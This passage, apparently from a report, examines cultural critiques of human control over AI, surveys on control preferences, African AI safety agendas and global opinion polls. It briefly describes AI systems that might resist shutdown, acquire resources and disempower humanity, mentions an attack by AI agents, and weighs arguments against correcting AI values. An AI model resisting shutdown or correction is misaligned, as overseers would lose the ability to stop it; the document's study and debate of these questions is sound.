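One alternative is to measure the share of a nation's people who die. If losing a tenth of any nation counted as a catastrophe, the threshold would be about 1,000 deaths in Tuvalu and 24 million in Nigeria. This would help account for what is lost, beyond the lives themselves, when a small nation is destroyed. But in India the threshold would be nearly 150 million, so a disaster could kill 100 million Indians without counting as a catastrophe. Used alone, the measure would give each death less weight in a more populous nation.

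A better rule would count a disaster if it killed either ten million people anywhere or a tenth of any nation. This would cover Tuvalu without excluding the 100 million Indians. It would still leave out Indigenous peoples who have no state unless the rule said "people" instead of "nation", and someone would then have to decide which groups qualify. With that wording, a bus crash that killed 30 members of a people of 300 would also count. Any rule based on deaths would miss the loss of a people's way of life when most of its members survive.

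The money threshold could also be relative, such as one per cent of annual output, which would be about $120 million in Malawi and $310 billion in the United States. Cyclone Freddy would easily meet this threshold, but a billion-dollar loss in California would not. A state legislature is unlikely to accept so high a threshold for its own residents, but it could keep the $1 billion figure and add the relative one as an alternative.

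Disaster specialists have also defined a disaster as an event that exceeds a community's ability to cope using its own resources. This definition accounts for vulnerability, which a death count leaves out, but it would be much harder to enforce. A developer testing a model before release can ask whether it might help someone kill more than 50 people, but cannot easily predict which town will suffer or how many generators its hospital will have.

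These alternatives would make the most difference to scholars and funders, whose thresholds can exclude the loss of a whole nation. The state laws already cover the deaths of 51 people anywhere, so lowering that number would matter less than widening the list of causes or counting repeated harms together. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but this duty does not extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

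## Human control over AI as a culturally specific ideal

The survival-first standard assumes that people ought to control AI. So do laws that require developers to report a loss of control even when few people are hurt. Some scholars, including Indigenous scholars, object that "keeping control" rests on seeing humans as masters and machines as servants. They think this view is specific to the modern West, and that Western thinkers have mistaken it for a universal ideal.

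### Making kin with machines

In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Lewis, Arista and colleagues develop this criticism from Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought. They were answering a manifesto by Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had warned against treating people as tools but still approved of designing AI around human well-being. They reply that "man is neither height nor centre of creation", and want people to find a place for AI in the networks of kinship that already include animals, rocks and oceans.

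Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, writes that people imagine current AI as a tool or slave that increases the wealth and *mana* (power or prestige) of its developers. Such a one-sided relationship upsets *pono*, or right balance, among humans as well as between humans and machines. Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, explains that the Cree circle of kinship has room for everything, including things that are inanimate in the Cree language. Suzanne Kite, who draws on Lakota thought, argues that the Western habit of treating humans and non-humans as resources comes from what the philosopher Jim Cheney calls an "epistemology of control", which Kite ties to colonisation, capitalism and slavery.

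They are concerned about the machines, in case these turn out to deserve respect, and about people, because a readiness to treat the human-like as slaves "debases every human relation it touches", including the master's. That could be true even if machines feel nothing. But showing this would take evidence that people who give orders to software come to treat one another worse, and the essay offers only the history of human slavery.

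The essay led to two workshops in Hawaii in 2019 and then to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). The paper warns that people who think about AI only through a "Western techno-utilitarian lens" may create relationships "akin to that of a master and slave". Its guidelines say that AI systems belong to the circle of relationships and that each community decides their status by its own customs. In one contribution, Jason Edward Lewis imagines young Hawaiians growing up with three AIs and making decisions with them. One AI is based on Hawaiian ideas of land and family, another on the Blackfoot language, and the third on the nervous system of an octopus.

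Neither text claims to speak for Indigenous peoples, and the essay shows how much they disagree. Pechawis raised the idea of AI as kin at a dinner party of mostly Native friends from several nations. Most opposed it, some vehemently. One guest wrote afterwards that AI had already developed as "exploitative, capitalist technology". Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, said he would accept an AI as a relative, but pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

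A dinner party cannot establish how common a view is among Indigenous people, but it is enough to show that they do not all regard AI as kin. The picture of humans as masters and AI as their servant could still be particular to one culture, even if people outside that culture do not agree on an alternative.

### Relational ideas in other traditions

Writers from other traditions make similar objections. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) quotes a scholar who describes the idea of culture "gaining mastery over nature" as particular to one way of thinking, although the West presents it as the height of human development. In a related finding, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, reports that many of them treat humans and machines as rivals. It traces this habit to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass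 for a person in conversation. The review included only papers in English, so it cannot show whether people who write in Chinese or Arabic picture AI differently.

Ubuntu, a philosophy from southern Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. Confucian thinkers understand people through their roles, such as parent, child or ruler. Both leave less room than Western individualism for a lone human imposing his will on a passive world. But neither requires people to treat machines as equals. In most of the classic Confucian relationships, one party has authority over the other and both have duties. A Confucian might therefore object to a master who owes his servants nothing, but not to authority itself. A follower of ubuntu could judge AI by how it affects relationships among people, without counting it as a member of the community.

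*The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development* (Kim, Kalender and colleagues, 2025) borrows from Buddhism to rethink technology projects for marginalised communities in European cities. Korean Seon monks used the white cloud to symbolise a state without mind or self. Kim and colleagues conclude that it is valuable to observe how people now develop AI, even without acting to change it. This may be good advice for designers who would otherwise rush into a community with a product, but not for someone watching a system do damage. They also call technology "a tool that does what we tell it to do", which may not be what we want. People who fear losing control of AI describe the problem in almost the same way.

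At least one prominent supporter of symbiosis between humans and AI sees it as compatible with human control. The Chinese AI scientist Yi Zeng proposes a "symbiotic society" in which humans and AI adapt to each other's values. He also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in July of that year he told the UN Security Council that human control over AI weapons must be sufficient, effective and responsible.

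### What American and Chinese participants wanted

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the wish for control over AI varies with culture. They contrast two models of the self. In the independent model, which they associate with European Americans, people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on them. In the interdependent model, which they associate with China, people see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. The researchers expected African Americans to use both.

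A pilot study tested this assumption with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants chose one of seven pictures, which used arrows of different sizes to show how much people influence their environment and how much it influences them, to represent their ideal. Scores ran up to 7, which meant that the person has the stronger influence. The average was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants. The two American groups did not differ reliably.

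The main study surveyed new participants. Each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, designed to manage a home, look after health, help a team, teach, protect wildlife or run a factory. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel connected to it. Finally, they made nine choices between a more passive AI and a more active one.

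| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 127 | 105 | 116 |
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Wanted AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Wanted AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Wanted AI to set the terms on which it deals with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |
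| Active options chosen, on average | 24% | 36% | 68% |

Chinese participants considered control less important than either American group did. Their average was 0.49 points below that of European Americans, or 0.44 points after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. African Americans resembled European Americans on control and fell between the other groups on connection.

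But the Chinese average was still well above the midpoint of 3, and Ge and colleagues say it reflects a desire to control AI. Chinese participants also rated control almost as highly as connection, so they seem to have wanted both. Cultural group accounted for only 5% of the variation in ratings of control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the preference for active AI. The study is therefore better evidence that European Americans want to keep AI at a distance than that they are unusual in wanting to control it.

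The last choice in the table is harder to dismiss. About half of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms, which sounds like giving up much control. But they were choosing between two short phrases, and none of the six systems was dangerous. Someone might be happy to let a teaching program decide how a lesson goes and still expect the school to be able to switch it off.

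The question about "control over what the AI does" is also ambiguous, because the phrase could mean having the AI carry out every order or being able to intervene when something goes wrong, and the answers do not show which meaning participants had in mind. In addition, the measures were new, and the samples were small and differed in gender and age. The Chinese participants were 70% men with an average age of 32, while the European Americans were 46% men with an average age of 40.

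Nobody seems to have repeated the study directly, but related work supports part of it. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes research in which Chinese and Japanese adults viewed conversations with chatbots more positively than American adults did. The researchers attributed this to a greater tendency to see human qualities in technology, which was strongest among the Chinese adults. Since these results concern connection, they provide little evidence about control.

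*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) complicates any simple contrast between East and West. The desire for humanlike AI increased with a country's cultural distance from the United States. Yet when Japanese participants used a more humanlike AI, they trusted it less, were less inclined to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend. People's stated preferences about an imaginary AI may therefore poorly predict their reactions to a real one, a limitation Ge and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

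### What officials mean by human control

In 2026, leaders from very different political and religious traditions endorsed human control. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reports that, by China's account, President Xi told President Trump at their September talks in Washington that their countries could continue a dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

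Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both sides agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI systems.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, EconoTimes reported in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A month earlier, Pope Leo XIV had told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic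 World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026).

These statements count against the view that only Western individualists care about controlling AI. The Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' study gave control the lowest rating, but China's government calls for it as readily as Britain's does. A critic could answer that a government's position may not reflect its country's culture. As modern states, China and Britain may share an interest in control that many of their citizens do not. The critic could also point out that Indigenous nations had no delegation at the Shenzhen talks.

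The leaders also mean different things by the phrase. The British proposal is mostly about being able to step in and find out what went wrong. Bessent's version covers only military decisions. It requires a human to take part in all of them, but its ban on AI acting on its own applies only to major military actions. An officer who approved hundreds of AI-chosen targets with no time to check them might satisfy this version. China's emphasis on misuse is as much about controlling the people who use AI as about controlling AI itself.

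Pope Leo warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which is his main concern. His warning conflicts with the Indigenous working group's guidelines, under which communities are expected to work out "the use, role and rights of AI entities" from their own protocols.

The American and Chinese leaders disagree about what should follow from the principle of human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump resisted curbs on AI in September while Xi urged safeguards. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation in November. Both leaders would presumably object to an AI that nobody could stop, but they have not agreed on who should be able to stop an AI or what should happen to a company that builds an unstoppable one.

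### Mastery and the power to stop

The criticism is much stronger against control as mastery than against control as accountability. Mastery means that AI exists to serve human purposes and has no claims of its own. Accountability means that someone can stop a system, correct it and answer for what it does. Either can exist without the other. A hospital can suspend surgeons, investigate their mistakes and make them retrain without owning them, while a slave owner may be accountable to nobody.

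The warning about masters and slaves applies to mastery, not to all forms of control. Indigenous texts often set strict requirements for accountability. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group wants AI systems that Indigenous communities develop or use to be accountable to those communities "first and foremost". Kinship also allows for stopping someone, as when a parent pulls a child away from a fire.

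Many people seem to want something closer to human accountability for AI than to mastery over it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of preferences about AI in everyday life and work, participants trusted human-AI teams about as much as human workers and more than AI agents alone. They could favour a large role for AI and still want a human to share responsibility.

The case for being able to stop AI does not depend on humans ranking above machines. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter to Burnham from the government's AI Security Institute, which says there are "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If so, it is prudent to be able to stop one, whether we think of it as a tool, a colleague or a relative. Kinship also depends on both sides keeping their obligations. Kite describes the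 Lakota *huŋká* ceremony for making relatives, in which people who want to become kin must be generous, even if that means giving away all their possessions. Nobody yet knows how to check whether an AI would keep such obligations.

The distinction between mastery and accountability becomes less clear as AI grows more capable. A hospital can retrain its surgeons but cannot rewrite what they care about, whereas correcting an AI may mean rewriting its values. If the AI has interests of its own, this is much closer to mastery. Developers may also be able to switch off a very capable system only if they have trained it not to resist, which makes the system more like an obedient servant.

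Defenders of human control can reply that AI obedience is a precaution until people can reliably tell which systems deserve trust. Critics may point out that colonial governments also described their rule as temporary guardianship. The defenders have a good reason for caution, but they would be more convincing if they said what evidence would lead them to loosen control.

Stopping AI is easier to defend across traditions than correcting or directing it, because it requires the fewest assumptions about what AI is for. Directing AI towards human purposes is the hardest to defend, since it comes closest to treating AI as a servant.

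### Which humans are in control

None of this settles who should control AI. Moneycontrol reports that at the September summit Xi described keeping AI under human control as a responsibility of the world's two largest powers. For people in other countries, that could mean living with AI that Americans or Chinese people control.

Pechawis fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" that apply the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples, not a rogue superintelligence that destroys humanity. Perfect control would not prevent this and might make it worse, because a system that always obeys would carry out an unjust order that a human official might refuse. Such an AI would be a success by the survival-first standard as long as some people controlled it.

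People in different countries also disagree about which humans to trust. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared public preferences about AI in policing, warfare and the workplace. Support for government authority was strongest in China in all three areas. Brazilians and South Africans slightly preferred private to government authority in the workplace, but not in policing or warfare. On warfare, the Chinese strongly preferred national governance, while Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. People who agree that humans should control AI could therefore want very different institutions.

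Varshney wants to spread control more widely. He argues that a company behaves like a colonial power when it trains a model to follow the company's own idea of right and wrong and keeps the model closed, leaving everyone else to live with its "commandments". Drawing on Hindu ideas of *viśeṣa-dharma*, or right conduct that depends on context, he proposes that communities adapt open models to their own values. For example, Jacaranda Health, an organisation in East Africa, trained Meta's open Llama 2 model further on Kiswahili text so that it could answer local questions about health and farming.

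Some of the strongest critics of mastery want this kind of control for themselves. The Indigenous working group writes in its guidelines that communities "must control" how others collect and use their data. In a short story in the same collection, Michael Running Wolf imagines a Hawaii that has regained its sovereignty, where Hawaiians control the AI and use it to control tourists. Every visitor must use an AI guide. The government penalises the use of languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings and uses social credit scores to encourage respect for local culture.

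Varshney's remedy reduces safety because nobody can shut down every copy of an open model. A company could instead let communities adapt a model that it keeps on its own computers. The company could then shut the model down in an emergency, but it could also do so whenever it liked, so the communities would still depend on its permission.

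## The reply that avoiding catastrophe is a shared interest

Some of the people these critics claim to speak for want governments to do more to prevent an AI catastrophe. Several African researchers share the complaints about colonialism, foreign dependence and exclusion from decisions, but argue that a poor country has its own reasons to help prevent an AI disaster, because it cannot opt out of one that happens elsewhere.

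### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks AI poses to Africa and proposes a plan for reducing them. Most of the 25 co-authors work at African universities and research centres. The paper sorts the risks into the same three groups as the International AI Safety Report.

| Type of risk | Examples | Why Africa is exposed |
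|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Election deepfakes, police surveillance, voice-cloning fraud, armed groups seizing AI-enabled weapons | Fragile democratic institutions, poorly enforced data laws, continuing insurgencies |
| Malfunction | Unreliable medical tools, biased lending and content moderation | Models trained mostly on Western data, power cuts, little local data |
| Systemic | Lost outsourcing jobs, water use, electronic waste | Dependence on work that AI can automate, water shortages, few laws on electronic waste |

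Some of this harm has already happened. During the Tigray War in Ethiopia, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech made ethnic conflict worse. Other harm would be economic. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and foreign companies may stop hiring them if software can do the same work.

African countries also have limited means of checking AI systems. Segun and colleagues cite an index that found any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. The continent has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it difficult for local researchers to run complex tests on the most advanced models. They make five proposals:

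1. Base AI policy on human rights, with most attention to the people whom AI is likeliest to harm.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test local models, study regional risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
3. Teach schoolchildren, officials and the public about AI and its dangers.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
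5. Hold an annual African Union forum for all 55 member states, which would also bargain collectively with technology companies.

This agenda offers little evidence that Africans share the fear of extinction. The word "existential" appears only in a definition of the field of AI safety. A passage whose heading includes "loss of control" is about extremists hijacking military technology and mercenaries using AI without oversight, and the early warning system would look for fake content. However, the proposed institute would test frontier models, which people who fear extinction also want, so they and the agenda's supporters could back the same institute for largely different reasons.

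### Six dangers from highly capable AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, address extinction directly. Their paper, which the Canadian think tank CIGI published, is about AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people. They expected it within five to ten years and describe six dangers:

- **A harsher economy.** Many poor countries compete by offering cheap labour. If AI and robots become cheaper still, companies will move the work back to rich countries, which will also collect most of the profits.
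- **Worse wars.** Autonomous weapons let leaders start a war at less risk to their own soldiers. Outside powers that have reportedly supplied drones to the factions in Sudan could supply these too.
- **Lasting dictatorship.** AI agents could watch dissidents day and night. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but obedient machines would not.
- **Manipulation.** Surveys find more trust in AI in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries, so people there may be slower to suspect that a system is misleading them.
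- **Cultural subordination.** Developers train models largely on Western text and correct them according to Western judgements. Adding local data afterwards may not change the values underneath.
- **Mass death.** An AI system with goals that conflict with human well-being might resist shutdown, acquire resources and disempower humanity. The worst result would be extinction.

The first five dangers depend on weaknesses that Abungu and colleagues find in many Global South countries, such as dependence on cheap labour or corrupt courts. They cite no such weakness when explaining mass death, and a hostile superintelligence would presumably be as deadly in Ottawa as in Nairobi. But they add that mass deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust if the technology had mainly benefited the North.

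They also say that extinction would conflict with the care for future generations found in many Global South traditions. This is a useful reply to critics who treat concern for the distant future as a Western invention, but the paper cites only one source for it, a 1955 work on communities in southern Africa. Caring about one's descendants is also a much more modest commitment than maximising the number of future lives.

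Abungu and colleagues doubt that national laws can protect these countries. People can get round a ban on an online AI system with a virtual private network, and the computers running the system may be abroad. When Abungu and colleagues wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated AI use in its country. They therefore want governments to act while others are still developing the technology, by appointing expert groups on highly capable AI, covering its risks in national policy, and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western states.

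### The ILINA Program

Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan organisation that trains African researchers in AI safety and publishes research. Its fellows study questions such as who should be liable when AI causes large-scale harm and how European AI law will affect the Global South. Applicants can also propose to work out how a disaster that would not have happened without frontier AI might unfold in a poorer country, according to the program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*.

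Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, take up this last problem, using health care to illustrate why safety tests designed elsewhere may not be reliable in Africa. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has about a third of the health workers it needs for universal care. A medical model that passed its tests in a well-staffed hospital might do much more damage in a clinic where nobody is available to notice its mistakes.

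Ireri and colleagues also propose a relative threshold, which American state laws lack. They count an AI risk as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people over months or hundreds within weeks, or cost a country 5% of its annual output. Five percent is about $6.5 billion in Kenya and $41 million in São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. The harm must also be sudden and one that would not have occurred without frontier AI.

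This definition leaves out slow harm, just as many Western ones do. Ireri and colleagues would treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social effect of AI that needs different methods of study. The focus on sudden disasters is therefore not limited to people in rich countries.

They also consider whether Africa might face its own kinds of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. They think it more likely that African conditions would expose faults that could appear anywhere, because a model behaves less predictably in situations unlike its training. If they are right, a test in Kisumu could reveal a danger to people in California, and rich countries would have a selfish reason to pay for such tests.

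### From a shared danger to a reason to act

Together, these writers offer an argument for prevention that does not depend on longtermism or on trusting the companies that warn of extinction:

1. An AI catastrophe could cross borders, so a country can suffer from a system it did not build or approve.
2. Countries with the least money and the weakest public services would take longest to recover.
3. Countries with no part in making the rules would still bear the risk if the rules failed.
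4. A country can therefore reject the way powerful states and companies talk about AI risk and still want them to prevent a catastrophe.

Ireri and colleagues illustrate the second step with a disaster that costs $200 billion. In Britain this would be about 6% of annual output. The government could pay $175 billion from its reserves and borrow the remaining $25 billion, and insurance would cover part of the loss. In Kenya the same sum would be about 150% of annual output and 20 times its reserves. Kenya's currency could collapse, and the country could depend on a bailout for decades.

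The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the same event would usually destroy less property in a poorer country. If Kenya lost the same share of its output as Britain, the cost would be roughly $7 billion. Kenya's reserves of $10 billion would cover that, while Britain's would still not cover its own loss. The better reason to expect Kenya to recover slowly is that it has less insurance, less access to cheap credit and fewer doctors.

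The second step also doesn't apply to extinction, since no country would recover. The argument about extinction has to rely on the other steps, which give Kenya the same reason for concern as Canada.

A government might accept all this and leave prevention to others. If American and Chinese rules stop a catastrophe, Zambia will be safe whether or not it helped to write them. But those who write the rules may choose remedies that work mainly for themselves. Ireri and colleagues give the example of the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. Although everyone wanted to end malaria, the campaign applied much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were too weak to treat existing cases while money went to eradication.

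Africans play some part in international work on AI safety. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* notes that representatives from Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya advised the International AI Safety Report. But Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that "a seat at existing safety tables" is not enough. African countries also need institutions that can produce their own evidence. Otherwise they must rely on what foreign testers tell them about the systems they import.

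If Abungu and colleagues are right that rich countries will get most of the economic benefits, that is a further argument for caution. Suppose a new system has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise incomes by 10% in rich countries and 1% in poor ones. People in both would run the same risk, but those in poor countries would get much less in return and might reasonably want stricter limits. The conclusion could reverse if the system also brought medicine or teaching that poor countries lack, because a delay there might then lead to more deaths.

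### Ethics researchers who accept the danger

Some AI-ethics researchers also accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but dispute how much priority to give it. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, responding to the extinction statement in May 2023, allowed that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that a future AI would wipe out humanity. But they denied that preventing this was a "global priority", a term they reserved for problems that are urgent as well as important.

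Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could predict. A person using an AI system could do similar damage much sooner than an AI acting alone. If the signatories did think that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

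This argument about urgency is weaker than it was in 2023, before the attack by OpenAI's agents and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Someone who still thinks addressing the danger can wait needs newer evidence. The same events make it harder to dismiss the demand that companies stop.

Their worry that new rules would strengthen the leading companies does not depend on timing. They also asked whether there was "anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". A public that answered no could impose stricter limits than most of the companies warning of extinction have proposed.

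Lazar developed the point about control in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in Science with Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they opposed a narrowly technical approach to safety and wanted researchers to study AI as part of a wider social system. For example, a laboratory test may show that a model can write malicious code, but the damage it causes also depends on who can use it and whether its developer makes more money by releasing it quickly.

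That November, Lazar helped to organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used safety research there to argue for inclusion. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when an AI system pursues a goal that leaves out some of what a person cares about. Under certain mathematical assumptions, the system eventually sacrifices the things left out to get more of what the goal includes.

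The same mathematics applies if the omitted things matter to different people. Suppose three villages each receive 30 litres of water, and a program takes over the supply with instructions to maximise the harvest in the first two. If every extra litre helps their crops, the program will send all 90 litres to those two villages. The third village will be worse off than before, because it loses the water it had.

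Audience members pointed out that the result might not hold if the things people care about depend on one another. For instance, if the first two villages needed seed from the third, the program would have to leave the third village some water. The argument is also limited to whose interests are in the program's instructions. The third village could send a delegate to every meeting and still get no water if nobody changed the instructions.

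Marie-Therese Png, an Oxford researcher who also spoke at the workshop, argued that people in power decide what counts as a risk. Png wanted affected communities in the Global South to help design and govern AI, but warned that inclusion could leave exploitation in place. Participants also asked how to keep lengthy consultation from delaying justice. People who fear an imminent catastrophe have the same worry about delay.

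### Shared aversion and shared priority

People who all want to avoid an outcome share an aversion, but they share a priority only if they would also give up similar things to avoid it. Two families may both dread a house fire, but one buys a sprinkler system and the other spends the money on school fees.

The African texts are good evidence that Western longtermists are not the only people who want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but they do not show that avoiding one is a shared priority. The CIGI paper lists six dangers, and extinction is one part of the last. Abungu also co-wrote *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), which urges Global South governments to support measures against a global AI catastrophe. Its conclusion adds that preventing one is not "obviously the most significant problem anyone could be working on".

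One of the questions in ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* is how to get Global South governments "to be more concerned" about existential risks from AI. This question would be unnecessary if those governments already put the risks first, and their strategies, as described earlier, mostly emphasise development. Similarly, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that rival groups in the AI-ethics debate largely want the same good outcomes from AI but have clashed over priorities and solutions.

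A shared aversion to catastrophe is enough to justify measures that require little sacrifice, such as expert groups, better tests and a share in negotiations. These are most of what Abungu and colleagues ask for. Supporters of the survival-first standard, or of a long pause that delays useful medicine, cannot rely on that aversion alone. They need to show that the benefit is worth the sacrifice to the people who would make it. Cost-benefit analysis can help with this even for people who reject longtermism.

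### Who speaks for whom, and who pays

None of these researchers was elected. At a webinar on AI safety, Brookings (2025) introduced a junior research scholar from ILINA as "representing Africa", a continent of about 1.5 billion people. Segun and colleagues acknowledge that experts in the diaspora, academics and civil-society groups do much of the research and policy work. The main papers are also less independent of one another than they look. Abungu co-wrote the CIGI paper, the African agenda and the study of safety tests, and two other researchers worked on both the agenda and the study.

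Donors who worry about existential risk pay for some of this work. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $369,000 for ILINA, about 1% of the total recommended that year. The funder was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to research on existential risk. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* records a request for $12,000 stipends, partly to prepare Africans for "high-impact AI x risk work". Each stipend would be roughly five times Kenya's annual output per person, so it could influence which subject a talented graduate chooses.

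Money can affect the evidence without changing anyone's mind. A donor can find people who already agree and help them publish, while people who think extinction is a distraction look for support elsewhere. ILINA, in asking how to make governments more concerned, also assumes that they should be. The number of African papers on catastrophic AI is therefore weak evidence of how many Africans share the concern.

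The funding weakens the arguments themselves much less. Anyone can check whether a national ban would stop people from using a foreign AI system, whoever paid the person who raised the question. Some of the money also comes from governments rather than safety donors. Canada's development research centre and the British foreign office fund an African safety hub in Cape Town, according to UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*. Those governments have their own interests, including influence over international AI rules.

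Critics of existential-risk framing are open to the same doubts. Singh and Vale wrote about the Global South for an American institute, and nobody elected them either. The Ford Foundation's more recent grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute is larger per year than Tallinn's 2025 grant to ILINA. Ford supports work on present harms, so it can also select people who already share its concerns. Some donors support both sides. In the same round that funded ILINA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work connects present harms with existential risk, helped evaluate grants on fairness in that round.

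## What surveys and diplomatic texts show about shared concern

The views of a small group of researchers, whoever funds them, cannot show how many other people fear an AI catastrophe. Opinion surveys reach far more people, but they measure several attitudes that are easy to confuse. People may feel nervous about AI without expecting humans to lose control of it, or expect a loss of control but think extinction very unlikely. Few surveys have asked people worldwide about extinction, or about whether preventing it should be the top priority.

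### General worry about AI

Four recent surveys cover most of the world's largest countries. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The international polling company Ipsos runs another every year (Ipsos 2026). GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* covers Generation Z, people born from about the late 1990s to the early 2010s. *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) summarises a poll by the British research firm Public First.

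| Survey | Sample | Question | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Poushter and colleagues | More than 33,000 adults in 25 countries, 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | Medians of 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally both, 16% mainly excited |
| Ipsos | 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries, 2026 | Do AI products make you nervous? Do they make you excited? | On average, 50% nervous and 51% excited |
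| GlobeScan | 31,960 people of all ages in 33 markets, 2025 | How serious a global problem are "the dangers of artificial intelligence"? | "Very serious" for between 12% and 40% of Generation Z, depending on the country |
| Public First, in Zhang and Johnson | More than 18,000 people in 15 countries | What are your top concerns for the next five years? | Just over a third included AI |

The same country can look worried in one survey and relaxed in another.

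| Country | Pew: more concerned than excited | Ipsos: nervous | Ipsos: excited | GlobeScan: young people who call the dangers very serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| India | 19% | 63% | 79% | 40% |
| South Africa | 30% | 53% | 68% | 39% |
| Nigeria | 24% | not surveyed | not surveyed | 28% |
| Brazil | 48% | 41% | 52% | 23% |
| Italy | 50% | 45% | 47% | 13% |
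| Japan | 28% | 31% | 47% | 12% |
| China | not surveyed | 40% | 83% | 13% |

India has the second-lowest figure in Pew's survey and ties with the United States for the highest in GlobeScan's. Question wording explains part of the difference. Pew asked people whether they were more concerned or more excited, while Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately. Since 63% of Indians told Ipsos that AI made them nervous and 79% that it made them excited, at least 42% must have said both. Many of the same people would presumably have told Pew they were equally concerned and excited.

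The samples differ too. Pew interviewed Indians face to face, and fewer than half of them had heard or read anything about AI. About a quarter gave no answer to the question about concern. GlobeScan surveyed people online, so it missed Indians without internet access, and the figure in the table covers only young people. Its samples average about 970 people of all ages per market, but the young groups are much smaller, so a gap of a few points between two countries may be due to chance.

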